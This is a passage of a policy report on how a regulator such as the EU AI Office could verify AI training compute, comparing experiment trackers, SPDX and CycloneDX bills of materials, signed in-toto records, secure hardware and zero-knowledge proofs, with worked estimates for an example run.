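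Confusion between HFU and MFU is harder to detect, because 53% and 40% are both plausible. The Commission lets developers leave out recomputed activations, so MFU is the relevant measure for the EU threshold. If a record contains only "utilisation: 40%" and the developer meant HFU with full recomputation, the compute that counts is 5.3 × 10²⁴, a quarter less than an analyst would calculate by reading it as MFU. Recomputation is an ordinary setting in training software, so the developer could save it as a parameter, and the analyst could then convert one measure into the other. Many developers recompute only some activations, in which case the record has to state how much they recompute.

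Calculating MFU from the tracker's token counts and timestamps would reveal a misreported utilisation, but would only repeat the architecture-based estimate.

### Converting MLflow logs to PROV

Researchers have tried to make tracker records comparable by translating them into a common format. Padovani and colleagues point out that most machine-learning frameworks save provenance in their own formats, which makes it hard to combine records from different tools. Schlegel and Sattler's 2023 tool, MLflow2PROV, combines MLflow records with the code's change history in Git in one PROV model, according to the project notes *MLFlow2PROV*. In the example run, this could show which version of the training script phase 1 used and who last changed it. The tool can write several PROV formats, and Ecosyste.ms lists examples for loading the output into searchable databases.

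Start and end times can survive such a conversion. *Building Bridges in Research* (Dass, 2025), a thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, describes a separate system that exports MLflow records using PROV and other vocabularies. Queries on the exported files returned the same training times as the MLflow logs, so L would be intact. The system captured over 70% of the fields automatically or partly automatically, and researchers had to type in the rest. Dass tested it on small classification models with two users, so the percentage may not apply to a large developer.

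MLflow2PROV inherits MLflow's gaps, including the preparation of data before training, as Pina notes. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) finds that four other common tools, including Weights & Biases, are also not built to record preprocessing steps. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of scientific software, concludes that recording the relationships between steps requires a layer beyond the tracker.

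These tools are most likely to miss data preparation. For the small models in much of this research, that may mean rescaling a few columns in a table, which takes almost no compute. But preparing data for a large language model can include generating and filtering synthetic text, and a regulator has to count the compute used for this.

Conversion also preserves ambiguities. If MLflow recorded a GPU utilisation of 95%, the PROV file will contain 95% under the same name. Someone has to write a list that matches each developer's names to common definitions, for example that "world_size" is the number of chips. They would need to do this only once per developer, unless the team changed its names, and the AI Office could check the list. The same step could remove learning rates and other trade secrets that have no bearing on compute, which might make developers more willing to hand over the result.

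### Whether the original record can be trusted

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that the tracker's record is the only authoritative account of how a model was produced. Someone who doubts the record for ordinary software can rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the results. This doesn't work for training, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different models, and nobody can recover a lost record by training again.

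The argument is weaker for compute than for lineage. A second run would use about the same number of FLOP even if it produced a different model, so the obstacle to checking the total by rerunning the training is the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips and hours also leave traces outside the tracker, in invoices, scheduling logs and electricity bills. But an invoice doesn't show which of a year's jobs contributed to the released model, or which synthetic dataset went into it. The tracker may well be the only source for that information, although Cesarano and Monperrus note that current trackers capture lineage only partially.

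A more serious objection is that users can change these records. MLflow does not let them alter a parameter once it is written, and they can add metrics but not change them. However, they can edit tags, which are labels attached to a run, even after the run has finished. They can also change a run's status and end time. Moving the end of phase 1 one day earlier would reduce the hardware total from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 9.8 × 10²⁴.

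The metrics would still show the chips working on the last day, so a program that compared them with the end time would catch this edit. It might not catch false metrics, because whoever logs a metric also supplies its timestamp. An engineer could add readings in December and date them March. These protections apply only to people who use MLflow's own interface, because MLflow keeps its data in an ordinary folder by default, or in a database if the team sets one up, and an administrator could edit either directly.

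Deletion is easier still. Databricks keeps deleted runs for 30 days, and when a user deletes a parent run, the option to delete all the runs beneath it is selected by default, according to its guide. If the team had grouped the restarts of phase 1 under one parent, a few clicks could remove the whole phase's records. Once the deletion is permanent, trying to restore a run produces the same error as if the run had never existed, according to Databricks' *Restore Run*. Weights & Biases leaves slightly more evidence, because it never lets anyone reuse a deleted run's ID. An analyst who found that ID in another file could confirm that the run had once existed, but not what it contained.

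A missing run is weak evidence of fraud, since engineers routinely delete failed experiments to reduce clutter. The AI Office may also ask about a run many months after training, when a 30-day recovery period is of no use. If a rule required developers to keep every run upstream of a released model, including the failed ones, they could no longer explain a missing run as routine cleanup. The logs would need little extra storage because they are far smaller than the checkpoints.

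Sending the logs to another company during training would make later changes harder to hide. Padovani and colleagues describe how Weights & Biases streams logs to the cloud, although customers can delete runs there too. Pina found that this streaming can fail on supercomputers whose processors can't reach outside networks, and the largest AI developers may block such access to protect their models. Developers that can't stream their logs could still give an outsider a hash of each day's logs without revealing their contents.

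## Bills of materials for AI models: SPDX and CycloneDX

Manufacturers have long kept bills of materials, which list the parts in a physical product. Software companies borrowed the idea because most programs contain many components that other people wrote. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a company with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can search the SBOM for that library instead of inspecting every program. A supplier can also hand over an SBOM with its product, whereas tracker logs normally stay inside a company.

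In 2021, an executive order led the US government to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to produce an SBOM. Many technology companies therefore already have tools that produce these files and staff who handle them. If these files could also hold the inputs to a compute estimate, regulators would not need to introduce a new format.

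The two dominant formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that began by recording software licences, and CycloneDX, which comes from the software security nonprofit OWASP and has been adopted as a standard by Ecma International. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists an AI product's code libraries but not the datasets or earlier models behind it, so both groups extended their formats. OWASP added machine-learning models in CycloneDX 1.5, and SPDX 3.0.1 (2024) covers AI models and datasets. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives four reasons for these bills of materials: finding malicious or vulnerable models, preparing for audits, tracing data and helping developers reproduce a model. It does not list measuring compute, although reproducing a model requires some of the same details.

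### SPDX's AI profile

SPDX groups its fields into profiles, and five fields in the AI profile concern training or energy. The entries below are for the example run and assume each chip draws 700 watts, excluding cooling.

| Field | Form | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| hyperparameter | Pairs of a name and a value | "batch size": "16 million tokens"; "steps": "937500" |
| informationAboutTraining | Text | "Dense model, trained in two phases on 15 trillion tokens" |
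| trainingEnergyConsumption | Quantity and unit | 4,816,896 kilowatt-hours |
| finetuningEnergyConsumption | Quantity and unit | None |
| inferenceEnergyConsumption | Quantity and unit | Energy per answer |

All five are optional. The conformance rules in SPDX's AI profile require only two statements about each model's licence, so a record can satisfy the profile without any information about training. A developer that enters an energy figure must give both the quantity and the unit.

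SPDX's *hyperparameter* property records settings chosen before training, such as the batch size or the number of layers. Multiplying the batch size in the table by the number of steps gives 15 trillion tokens processed, counting repeats, which is the D in the architecture formula. But developers choose the names and units themselves, and many state the batch size in texts instead of tokens. If each text had 8,000 tokens, the same batch size would be 2,000, and a program that interpreted this as a number of tokens would underestimate the compute by a factor of 8,000.

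A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group has a similar gap. It records 100 epochs, which a Croissant file could not show, but not the amount of data in each epoch. It also gives the energy used for inference but not for training.

SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field is free text, so it could hold everything a regulator wants. However, SPDX suggests using it to describe the data, algorithms, techniques and test scores, and none of its examples mentions chips or compute.

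SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January for testing, and warned that features might still change. Bennet (2026) says in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the new version adds a hardware profile for physical components and their links to software, and revises the AI profile. The hardware profile would be a natural place to record the type of chip. Neither the announcement nor Bennet's talk lists a new field for FLOP or chip-hours.

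### CycloneDX's machine-learning fields

CycloneDX puts a structured model card, adapted from a toolkit from Google's TensorFlow project, inside the bill of materials. The card has fields for the type of learning, the architecture, the datasets and energy consumption. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* registers names for further properties, including the parameter count (e.g. "7B"), number of layers, hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) and context length (the most tokens the model can process at once).

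These properties would allow a better architecture-based estimate than 6 · P · D, which leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its text. During training, that work takes about 12 operations per token for every layer, every unit of hidden size and every token of text length. Suppose the example model has 80 layers and a hidden size of 10,240, and that it trained on texts of 4,096 tokens:

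12 × 80 × 10,240 × 4,096 × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Adding this to the 9.54 × 10²⁴ from the simpler formula gives 1.01 × 10²⁵, the same as the hardware-based total. In this case the text length would explain the whole gap between the two estimates, and both would be above the EU threshold.

But CycloneDX records the context length of the finished model, and developers often train mainly on shorter texts and extend the limit near the end. If the finished model could process 131,072 tokens, someone who used that number in the calculation would get about 2.8 × 10²⁵ for training alone, which would be too high if the developer had trained mainly on shorter texts.

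For the making of a product, CycloneDX has a separate part called "formulation". Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* names the training of AI models as one of its uses. It consists of workflows, tasks and steps with inputs and outputs, much like PROV's activities. OWASP's guide shows a training workflow that lists the software and an Nvidia H100 chip as a "device". CycloneDX's *cdx:device Namespace Taxonomy* has a property for the quantity of a device, and workflows can have start and end times. Phase 1 could therefore look like this:

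```
"formulation": [ {
  "components": [ {
    "type": "device",
    "bom-ref": "phase-1-chips",
    "name": "(chip model)",
    "properties": [
      { "name": "cdx:device:quantity", "value": "8192" } ]
  } ],
  "workflows": [ {
    "bom-ref": "phase-1",
    "uid": "(unique ID)",
    "taskTypes": [ "other" ],
    "timeStart": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z",
    "timeEnd": "2026-03-27T00:00:00Z",
    "properties": [
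      { "name": "aiOffice:peakFlopPerSecond", "value": "1.0e15" },
      { "name": "aiOffice:modelFlopUtilisation", "value": "0.40" } ]
  } ]
} ]
```

The chip count and times use existing fields. The last two properties are invented, because CycloneDX has no names for peak speed or utilisation. The AI Office could register a prefix and define such names, but standard validation would do little to enforce the definitions. CycloneDX stores every property value as text, so a validator would accept "about 40%" or "forty".

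Even the registered names are easy to get wrong. The taxonomy defines the property "tune_method", but its example uses "tuning_method". It defines the number of layers under "hyperparameter" but lists it under "parameter" in the example. A program that searched for the defined names would miss both entries in a record copied from the examples.

Almost everything in a CycloneDX file is optional. At the top level, it needs only the format's name and version number. Version 1.7 was still the newest in November 2026, and its main additions, according to OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released*, concern cryptography, intellectual property and limits on sharing.

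| Quantity | SPDX 3.0.1 AI profile | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Free text | Device in the formulation |
| Number of chips | Free text | Registered property |
| Time in use | Free text | Start and end of a workflow |
| Peak speed and utilisation | Free text | Custom property |
| Parameters | Free text | Registered property |
| Tokens processed | Hyperparameters with names the developer chooses | Custom property |
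| Energy | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nine kinds of activity |
| Training compute in FLOP | No field | No field |

### From energy to compute

Energy is the one quantity related to compute for which both formats have a dedicated field with a unit. A regulator could convert it to FLOP as follows:

C = E · (H / W) · U

E is the energy in joules and W is the power that one chip draws in watts, so H / W is the number of operations per joule at peak speed. Dividing E by W gives the total chip time, N · L, so this is the same as the hardware formula, except that chip time is calculated from an electricity meter reading instead of taken from the chip log.

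The example run took 307,200 hardware days, including the synthetic data. At 700 watts per chip, it used 307,200 × 24 × 0.7 kWh, or about 5,160 MWh (1.86 × 10¹³ joules). A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs at most 1.43 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the chips could have performed 2.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. At 20% to 60% utilisation, they would have performed 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same inconclusive range as the one calculated from the hardware days in the EU's form.

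This range assumes that the regulator knows the type of chip. If the chips could perform twice as many operations per joule, both ends of the range would double. The SPDX profile has no field for the chip type other than free text, so an estimate based on an SPDX energy figure alone is even less certain.

The power assumption also matters because chips often draw less than their rated maximum. If the chips in the example were rated at 700 watts but averaged 600, the meter would show about 4,420 MWh. Dividing by 700 watts would then give 263,000 hardware days instead of 307,200. Even with the correct average utilisation of 38%, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ instead of 1.01 × 10²⁵.

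An energy figure is more useful for checking other entries. Suppose the developer recorded the metered 5,161 MWh but only half the hardware days. The two entries would imply 1,400 watts per chip, twice the rated maximum. To hide the missing hardware days, the developer would have to understate its energy use too. CycloneDX lets a developer name the energy supplier for each activity, so the regulator would know whom to ask for the bills. A bill may cover other work in the same data centre, but it still gives an upper bound on the energy the run used.

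The check fails if nobody knows what the energy figure covers. SPDX defines *trainingEnergyConsumption* as the energy consumed when training the model, and the definition doesn't mention cooling. The 1,400 watts per chip assumed for the EU's form included cooling, so the developer could explain the suspicious figure by claiming that it did too. A usable energy field needs to record whether the figure covers the chips, the servers or the whole building, and whether it was metered or estimated.

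Schemas also do not check whether a number makes sense. The official example for SPDX's *EnergyConsumptionDescription* is meant to record 0.0042 kilowatt-hours but enters 0.042, a tenfold error. OWASP's example, for an invented model, pairs 0.4 kilowatt-hours from natural gas with 31.22 tonnes of CO₂. Gas power emits roughly half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, so the emissions figure is more than 100,000 times too high. These values are probably placeholders, but both examples would pass validation because their structure and units are correct.

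### One figure per model or one per run

Contributors to SPDX's public issue tracker raised the more basic problem that a model may not have a single value for training energy. Training the same model again can take a different amount of energy, and each fine-tuning adds more.

Suppose phase 2 of the example run went wrong, so the developer repeated it from the phase 1 checkpoint and released the second result. Each attempt at phase 2 used about 1,380 MWh. The developer could report 4,820 MWh for the training that produced the released model or 6,190 MWh for everything it ran. The corresponding compute totals are 9.56 × 10²⁴ and 1.20 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fall on either side of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines would presumably leave out the abandoned attempt, which contributed nothing to the released model, but a regulator with only the larger energy figure could not subtract the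 energy that attempt used.

Recording energy for each run would solve this. The regulator could add up only the runs that led to the released model. It could also compare each run's energy with its hardware days, which would expose an implausible phase that an overall average might hide. A company that later fine-tuned the model could add its own entry without altering the original developer's. Per-run records would not include utilisation, though, so the conversion to FLOP would remain as uncertain as before.

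An earlier field list, *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, had one optional text field for energy. SPDX 3.0.1 has separate entries for training, fine-tuning and inference, but each entry consists only of a quantity and a unit. If a developer entered several training figures, the entries themselves would not show which run each belonged to.

CycloneDX can make that connection through a dated "citation", which links a value in the file to the workflow that produced it or the organisation that supplied it. A developer could link 3,440 MWh to phase 1 and attribute the chip count to its cloud provider. The regulator would then know which figures came from outside the company, but only if the provider had signed them, as with a PROV bundle.

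The categories are less helpful for synthetic data. CycloneDX's nine activities include data collection, data preparation, training and inference. Generating the example run's synthetic text used about 340 MWh. A developer could reasonably record that energy under data preparation, because the text became training data, or under inference, because a model produced it. A program that added up only "training" and "fine-tuning" would miss it either way.

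### Official lists of minimum contents

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) and the European Commission published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's cybersecurity agency led the work, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took part. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following the list could help companies with at least some duties under the EU AI Act.

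Those duties do not cover compute. The 50 elements fall into seven groups, covering topics including the model, its datasets and its security. None is for FLOP, energy, training time or the number of chips. The parameter count appears only as an example of what a developer might include among the model's properties. The training element links to documentation about the type of learning, and the hardware element links to an inventory of the equipment on which the system runs after release.

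The list includes some elements that would help with provenance: a hash of the model, a hash of each dataset, the model's predecessors and, for synthetic data, the methods used to create it. It also includes the author's digital signature and the stage at which the author generated the record, which could show whether someone wrote it during training or reconstructed it later.

The omissions make sense given the list's purpose, since a security team looking for a vulnerable component does not need chip-hours. The working group also states that particular sectors or jurisdictions may need further elements, so the AI Office could add a group for training compute without contradicting the list. The Commission's part in drafting the list might make that easier.

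In July, CISA and its partners, again including BSI, replaced the general US list for all software, which dated from 2021, with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the new version covers AI systems, raises the number of data fields from 7 to 17 and creates no legal requirement. The additions include hashes, digital signatures and records of how the file was generated, which would help in a dispute over tampering. The same article says the guidance has no test for missing components, and a regulator would have similar difficulty detecting a missing training phase.

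### The case for reusing these formats

Reusing these formats would save a great deal of work, because developers could add compute data to files that their tools already produce, and both formats can already identify components, attach hashes and name the author. At least one research tool, AIBoMGen, writes CycloneDX files during training. International standardisation would also give regulators a stable text to cite. CycloneDX is an Ecma standard, and in 2026 ISO put SPDX 3.0, including its AI profile, to a ballot as a draft international standard.

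Existing practice is weaker than this suggests. In *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 practitioners, including AI developers and lawyers, and interviewed eight of them. They identified 12 major challenges in creating and using bills of materials, including inadequate tools and difficulty keeping records current and verifying them. The AI model records that Erfan and colleagues generated from Hugging Face almost never included energy data. Legal pressure has also eased in the US. In January 2026, the government withdrew its general requirement for suppliers to attest to secure development and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

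A regulator that accepted both formats would have to translate between them, and their energy fields do not match. If a developer recorded the 340 MWh for the synthetic text under "data preparation" in CycloneDX, a converter would find no such category in SPDX. It would have to drop the figure or merge it with training, and the regulator might not know which it had done. The G7 list has an element for naming the format in use but doesn't choose between the two.

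The more serious objection is that these formats mainly describe what is in a product, while a compute estimate depends on how the product was made. CycloneDX's formulation field largely resolves this, because it can record the chips and dates for each phase. SPDX's AI profile does not, so a regulator starting today would have less to add to CycloneDX. With either format, the regulator would still need to define fields for utilisation, peak speed and tokens processed, and make them compulsory.

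A regulator would need to keep old versions of a model's bill of materials. Under Ecma's CycloneDX standard, software that finds several versions of the same bill of materials should use the most recent one. That is sensible for someone checking which library a product contains now, but a developer could lower a chip count in a later version, and the regulator's software would replace the original figure. The regulator should therefore collect the first version soon after training and compare every later one with it.

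## Signed records produced during training

A regulator that collects a bill of materials soon after training can detect later changes to it, but not changes that the developer made to the logs beforehand. If software signs a record as soon as each step of training ends, the developer has much less time to make such changes. Software companies already keep signed records of how they build programs, and several research groups have adapted the method to AI training.

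### How software makes a signed record

For phase 1 of the example run, the process would be:

1. Software hashes the inputs, such as the dataset and the configuration file.
2. The chips run the training.
3. The software hashes the output, checkpoint A.
4. The software writes a statement with these hashes and other details, such as the dates and the number of chips, and signs it with a secret key.
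5. Optionally, the software sends the statement or its hash to an append-only log, which people can add to but not alter.

The open-source project in-toto, which helps companies verify each step in producing their software, provides a format for the statement. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement needs a "subject", meaning the files it is about, with at least one hash for each. It also needs a type, which determines what the rest of the statement, the "predicate", can contain. If the AI Office published a type for training compute, the statement for phase 1 could look like this:

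```
{
  "_type": "(address of the in-toto version)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "checkpoint-A",
      "digest": { "sha256": "(hash of checkpoint A)" } } ],
  "predicateType": "(address of the AI Office's definition)",
  "predicate": {
    "inputs": [
      { "name": "data-1", "digest": { "sha256": "(hash)" } },
      { "name": "config-1", "digest": { "sha256": "(hash)" } } ],
    "start": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z",
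    "end": "2026-03-27T00:00:00Z",
    "chips": 8192,
    "peakFlopPerSecond": 1.0e15,
    "modelFlopUtilisation": 0.40
  }
}
```

The signature goes in an outer layer called the envelope, as SLSA's *Software attestations* explains.

Software that follows the specification matches files by hash rather than by name. A copy has the same hash wherever it is stored, so this fixes a problem with OpenLineage, where copying a dataset to another storage area gives it a new name and can break the trace. But if an engineer filters the synthetic text before copying it, the hash changes, so the filtering step needs its own statement.

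The predicate is optional, so a statement can be valid without any information about how the model was made. The AI Office would therefore have to make the predicate's fields compulsory.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds a standard way to describe how a company built a piece of software, and guidance on protecting the build process in stages. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that some developers have begun using it for fine-tuning. Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), covers only the model files. It lets a user check that a downloaded model is the one the developer released, but the signature would not show that phase 1 took place.

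A regulator could also use in-toto to check a series of statements against a policy that lists the required steps, their order and who may sign each one. The check would reveal a missing phase 2 if the policy required statements for both training phases. It would reveal the missing synthetic data job only if the policy required a statement for every private dataset.

A developer that holds the signing key could sign a second statement with a lower chip count and destroy the original. An append-only log makes this visible. Each entry is hashed, then those hashes are hashed together in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. Anyone who kept an earlier version of that final hash can check that the log still contains everything it did then. If the log's operator dates each entry, the log would also show if an engineer wrote March's readings in December, which is possible in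 MLflow.

### AIBoMGen, a platform that writes the record itself

In most of the tools covered so far, the developer's own software writes the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that instead trains the model for the developer and acts as a neutral observer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings through a restricted interface. The platform runs the training in a container, an isolated software environment, and hashes all the files. It then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials.

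| Part of the record | Contents | Use in a compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Datasets and starting model | Shows which data and earlier model the run used |
| Settings | Number of epochs, batch size, training framework | With the size of the dataset, gives the data processed, counting repeats |
| Environment | Container image and resource metrics | May help identify the hardware, but has no dedicated entry for utilisation or FLOP |
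| Outputs | Trained model, test scores and logs | The model's hash links the run to any later phase |

Anyone with the record can ask the platform to run four checks. The examples show what each check could detect if the platform had trained the example model.

| Check | What the platform does | Change it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Checks the file's structure and signature, then the in-toto record it refers to | Someone lowered the number of epochs in the file |
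| in-toto record | Checks the signatures and whether the recorded steps follow the rules | Someone removed an input from the record |
| One file | Hashes the file and compares the result with the record | The developer gave the regulator a different dataset |
| All stored files | Does the same for every file in the platform's storage | Someone replaced checkpoint A after training |

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on one machine with a consumer graphics card, an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060. Generating the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training took 13 seconds (5 epochs) or 231 seconds (100 epochs), so it made up 2.9% of the total time in the shorter run and 0.17% in the longer one.

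The time stayed constant because extra epochs don't make the files larger. Larger models would take longer to hash, but not long enough to matter. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a different system in which hashing a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds. At that rate, hashing a 200-gigabyte checkpoint from the example run would take about six minutes, at the end of a phase that lasted 25 days.

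The main drawback of AIBoMGen is that developers can't run their own code. The platform accepts only workflows that its operators have approved, which currently cover TensorFlow classification and regression tasks on tabular and image data. Vandendriessche and colleagues explain that a developer who could run arbitrary code during training might bypass the recording or falsify the result. The operators have to examine each new framework or script and add it to the platform before anyone can use it.

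This restriction rules out the platform for models covered by compute thresholds, because their developers write their own training software, change it often, and would be reluctant to let an outside platform run it. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. It is still useful to have someone other than the developer write the record, because a cloud provider could write part of it without controlling the training code.

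The platform currently signs everything with its own single key, but Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that each organisation could eventually control its own signing key. This planned change could weaken the platform's role as an observer, because a signature made with the developer's key would identify the developer without showing that the platform had observed the training. For a compute record, the AI Office should want the platform's signature as well.

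The platform also has no append-only log yet, and it doesn't link the records of successive runs. Phases 1 and 2 of the example run would produce two separate bills of materials. A regulator could still connect them, because the hash of checkpoint A would be listed as an output in one and an input in the other.

### Designs that rest on secure hardware

Secure hardware could let developers use their own code and still produce records that outsiders can trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can hash the program and sign the result with a key that the machine's owner can't extract. A regulator who knows the hash of an approved program can then confirm that the unaltered program produced the record.

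*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) uses this method to make model cards verifiable. The system trains the model inside Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for individual programs, then signs a statement containing hashes of the training data, settings, architecture and finished model. Recording and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. But SGX only protects computation on the CPU, which is far slower at training than a GPU. One text model with 2 million parameters took about two and a half days to train for five epochs.

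Atlas records every step in a model's development, including data preparation. Each signed record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the record for phase 2 would include the hash of the record for phase 1. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs store these records in C2PA, a format first used for tracing edits to photos and videos. They assume that developers, cloud providers and model-sharing sites may all be dishonest, which suits a regulator's position. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. However, Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect work on GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic in a large training run.

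AICert, from the French company Mithril Security, relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that logs a machine's state by storing hashes of the software it loads. AICert sets up a machine at a cloud provider, hashes the inputs, fine-tunes the model with a tool called Axolotl and hashes the result. It then obtains a signed copy of all the hashes from the provider. The *AICert tech overview* stresses that this shows only that particular code ran on some data, so someone else has to examine the code and data. Millet's *AICert v1.0* lists "compute usage" among the inputs that the certificate covers, but no step in the overview measures it.

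| Design | What it attests | Who or what a regulator must trust | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Training data, settings, architecture and finished model, plus test scores and individual answers | Intel's hardware and keys, and whoever certifies the datasets and measuring programs | Hugging Face's model card metadata |
| Atlas | Inputs and outputs of every step, and the software that ran it | The secure hardware, the log's operator and the organisations that manage the keys | C2PA, not a bill-of-materials standard |
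| AICert | Software, inputs and finished model | The cloud provider and AICert's own software | Its own certificate |

Vandendriessche and colleagues criticise Laminator for using a proprietary format. That seems a little harsh, since Duddu and colleagues designed its output to fit Hugging Face's existing metadata. But CycloneDX or SPDX tools would need a converter to read the output of any of the three designs.

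None of these designs attests a utilisation reading. Duddu and colleagues left properties that change while a program runs, such as carbon emissions, for later work. Secure hardware is more useful for the architecture-based estimate, because the program and its inputs largely determine the number of training operations. The developer could show the AI Office its architecture and settings files, and the office could check them against the signed hashes before calculating 6 · P · D.

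The developer might not need to reveal those files. Laminator can attest the result of any measurement written as a Python script, provided a trusted party has certified the script. The AI Office could certify a script that reads the files inside the secure hardware and outputs only the compute total.

### Extending secure hardware to GPUs

PAL*M, by some of the same researchers as Laminator, extends the method to GPUs. It combines Intel TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine, with an Nvidia H100 in a secure mode. The H100 signs a statement about its own firmware and configuration, and PAL*M includes this statement in the record.

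Large datasets are a problem for such systems because they don't fit in protected memory. They stay on ordinary disks, where someone could change them during training. PAL*M therefore hashes each text as the training software reads it. Training software reads texts in random order, so PAL*M combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

H = h(b₁)^m₁ · h(b₂)^m₂ · h(b₃)^m₃ · …

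Here h(b₁) is the hash of the first text as a number, m₁ is how many times the software read it, and so on for the other texts. The multiplication uses modular arithmetic, which keeps the result to a fixed length.

Chantasantitam and colleagues chose this hash to detect tampering, but it could also help verify how much compute a training run used. If the software keeps multiplying through every epoch, the hash for two passes over the dataset is the square of the hash for one. The combined hash would therefore distinguish one epoch from two, which a Croissant file can't do. A regulator who knew the hash for one epoch could square it and check whether the result matched the record.

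In a test with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, PAL*M added 5.6% to the training time when the data was read from disk and 0.014% when the data fitted in memory. The baseline machine was already running in secure mode, so these figures exclude the overhead of secure mode. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which that overhead was below 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2.

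Hashing the data would probably be practical even for the example run. PAL*M took about 2.4 milliseconds per text. At 4,096 tokens per text, the 15 trillion tokens would make about 3.7 billion texts, which would take a single processor core about 100 days. The 1,024 eight-chip servers in phase 1 could split that work and finish in less than three hours.

Scale is a more serious problem. The GPT-2 test took about seven hours on one chip, whereas the two training phases in the example run take nearly a million times as many chip-hours. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest to its own share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training for later work. Atlas also lacks such proofs. No published system of this kind can yet attest to a run on thousands of chips.

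Both groups also exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security analysis. This is reasonable when a developer rents machines in someone else's building, but less reassuring when the party under suspicion owns the data centre and has unlimited access to the chips.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. They let a developer show that it carried out a specified computation without revealing the data or the model. A proof takes seconds at most to check but is extremely slow to produce.

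*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems. One of these proves a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on an Nvidia A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The example run has about 940,000 steps, each of which updates all 100 billion parameters. Even if that ratio held at this scale, proving every step would take about 1,000 times as much work as the training.

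Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that needs much less compute, which shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks. The compute needed for this proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the proof can't show how much compute the training took.

Proving a random sample of training steps would take far less computation than proving them all. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer publish hashes of its data, architecture and starting model before training. During training, software would also hash selected intermediate results. An auditor would then choose some steps at random, and the developer would repeat them and prove that the results matched the published hashes. As with rerunning training segments from saved checkpoints, the developer has to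 keep copies of the model as well as records, and repeat some of the work.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs. Most of that comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time. They cite an earlier estimate that proving training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Nobody has built the full system. They list 13 open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. For now they cover only the initial training of dense models, and mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres would need further work.

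### What a signature settles

A valid signature shows which key signed a record and that the record hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that a utilisation reading was correct when the software captured it, or that the developer recorded every run.

If the monitoring software in phase 1 reported 30% utilisation when the chips actually achieved 40%, the hardware total for the example run would fall from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Every hash would still match and every signature would still be valid, because the software would have signed the number it received.

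The same limits apply to records of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes tests of a system that signs these records, dates them with an outside timestamp and enters them in an append-only log. The system detected all three kinds of tampering tested. But the records covered only about 65% of the kinds of evidence expected in the test scenarios, because the system does not yet capture some types of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

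Signing can still discourage false reporting. If the head of infrastructure has to sign each phase's record, they can't easily claim later that a figure in it came from a draft or a colleague's spreadsheet. A signed log would also be strong evidence if it contradicted the developer's answer to a request from the AI Office.

### Chip counters and authenticated telemetry

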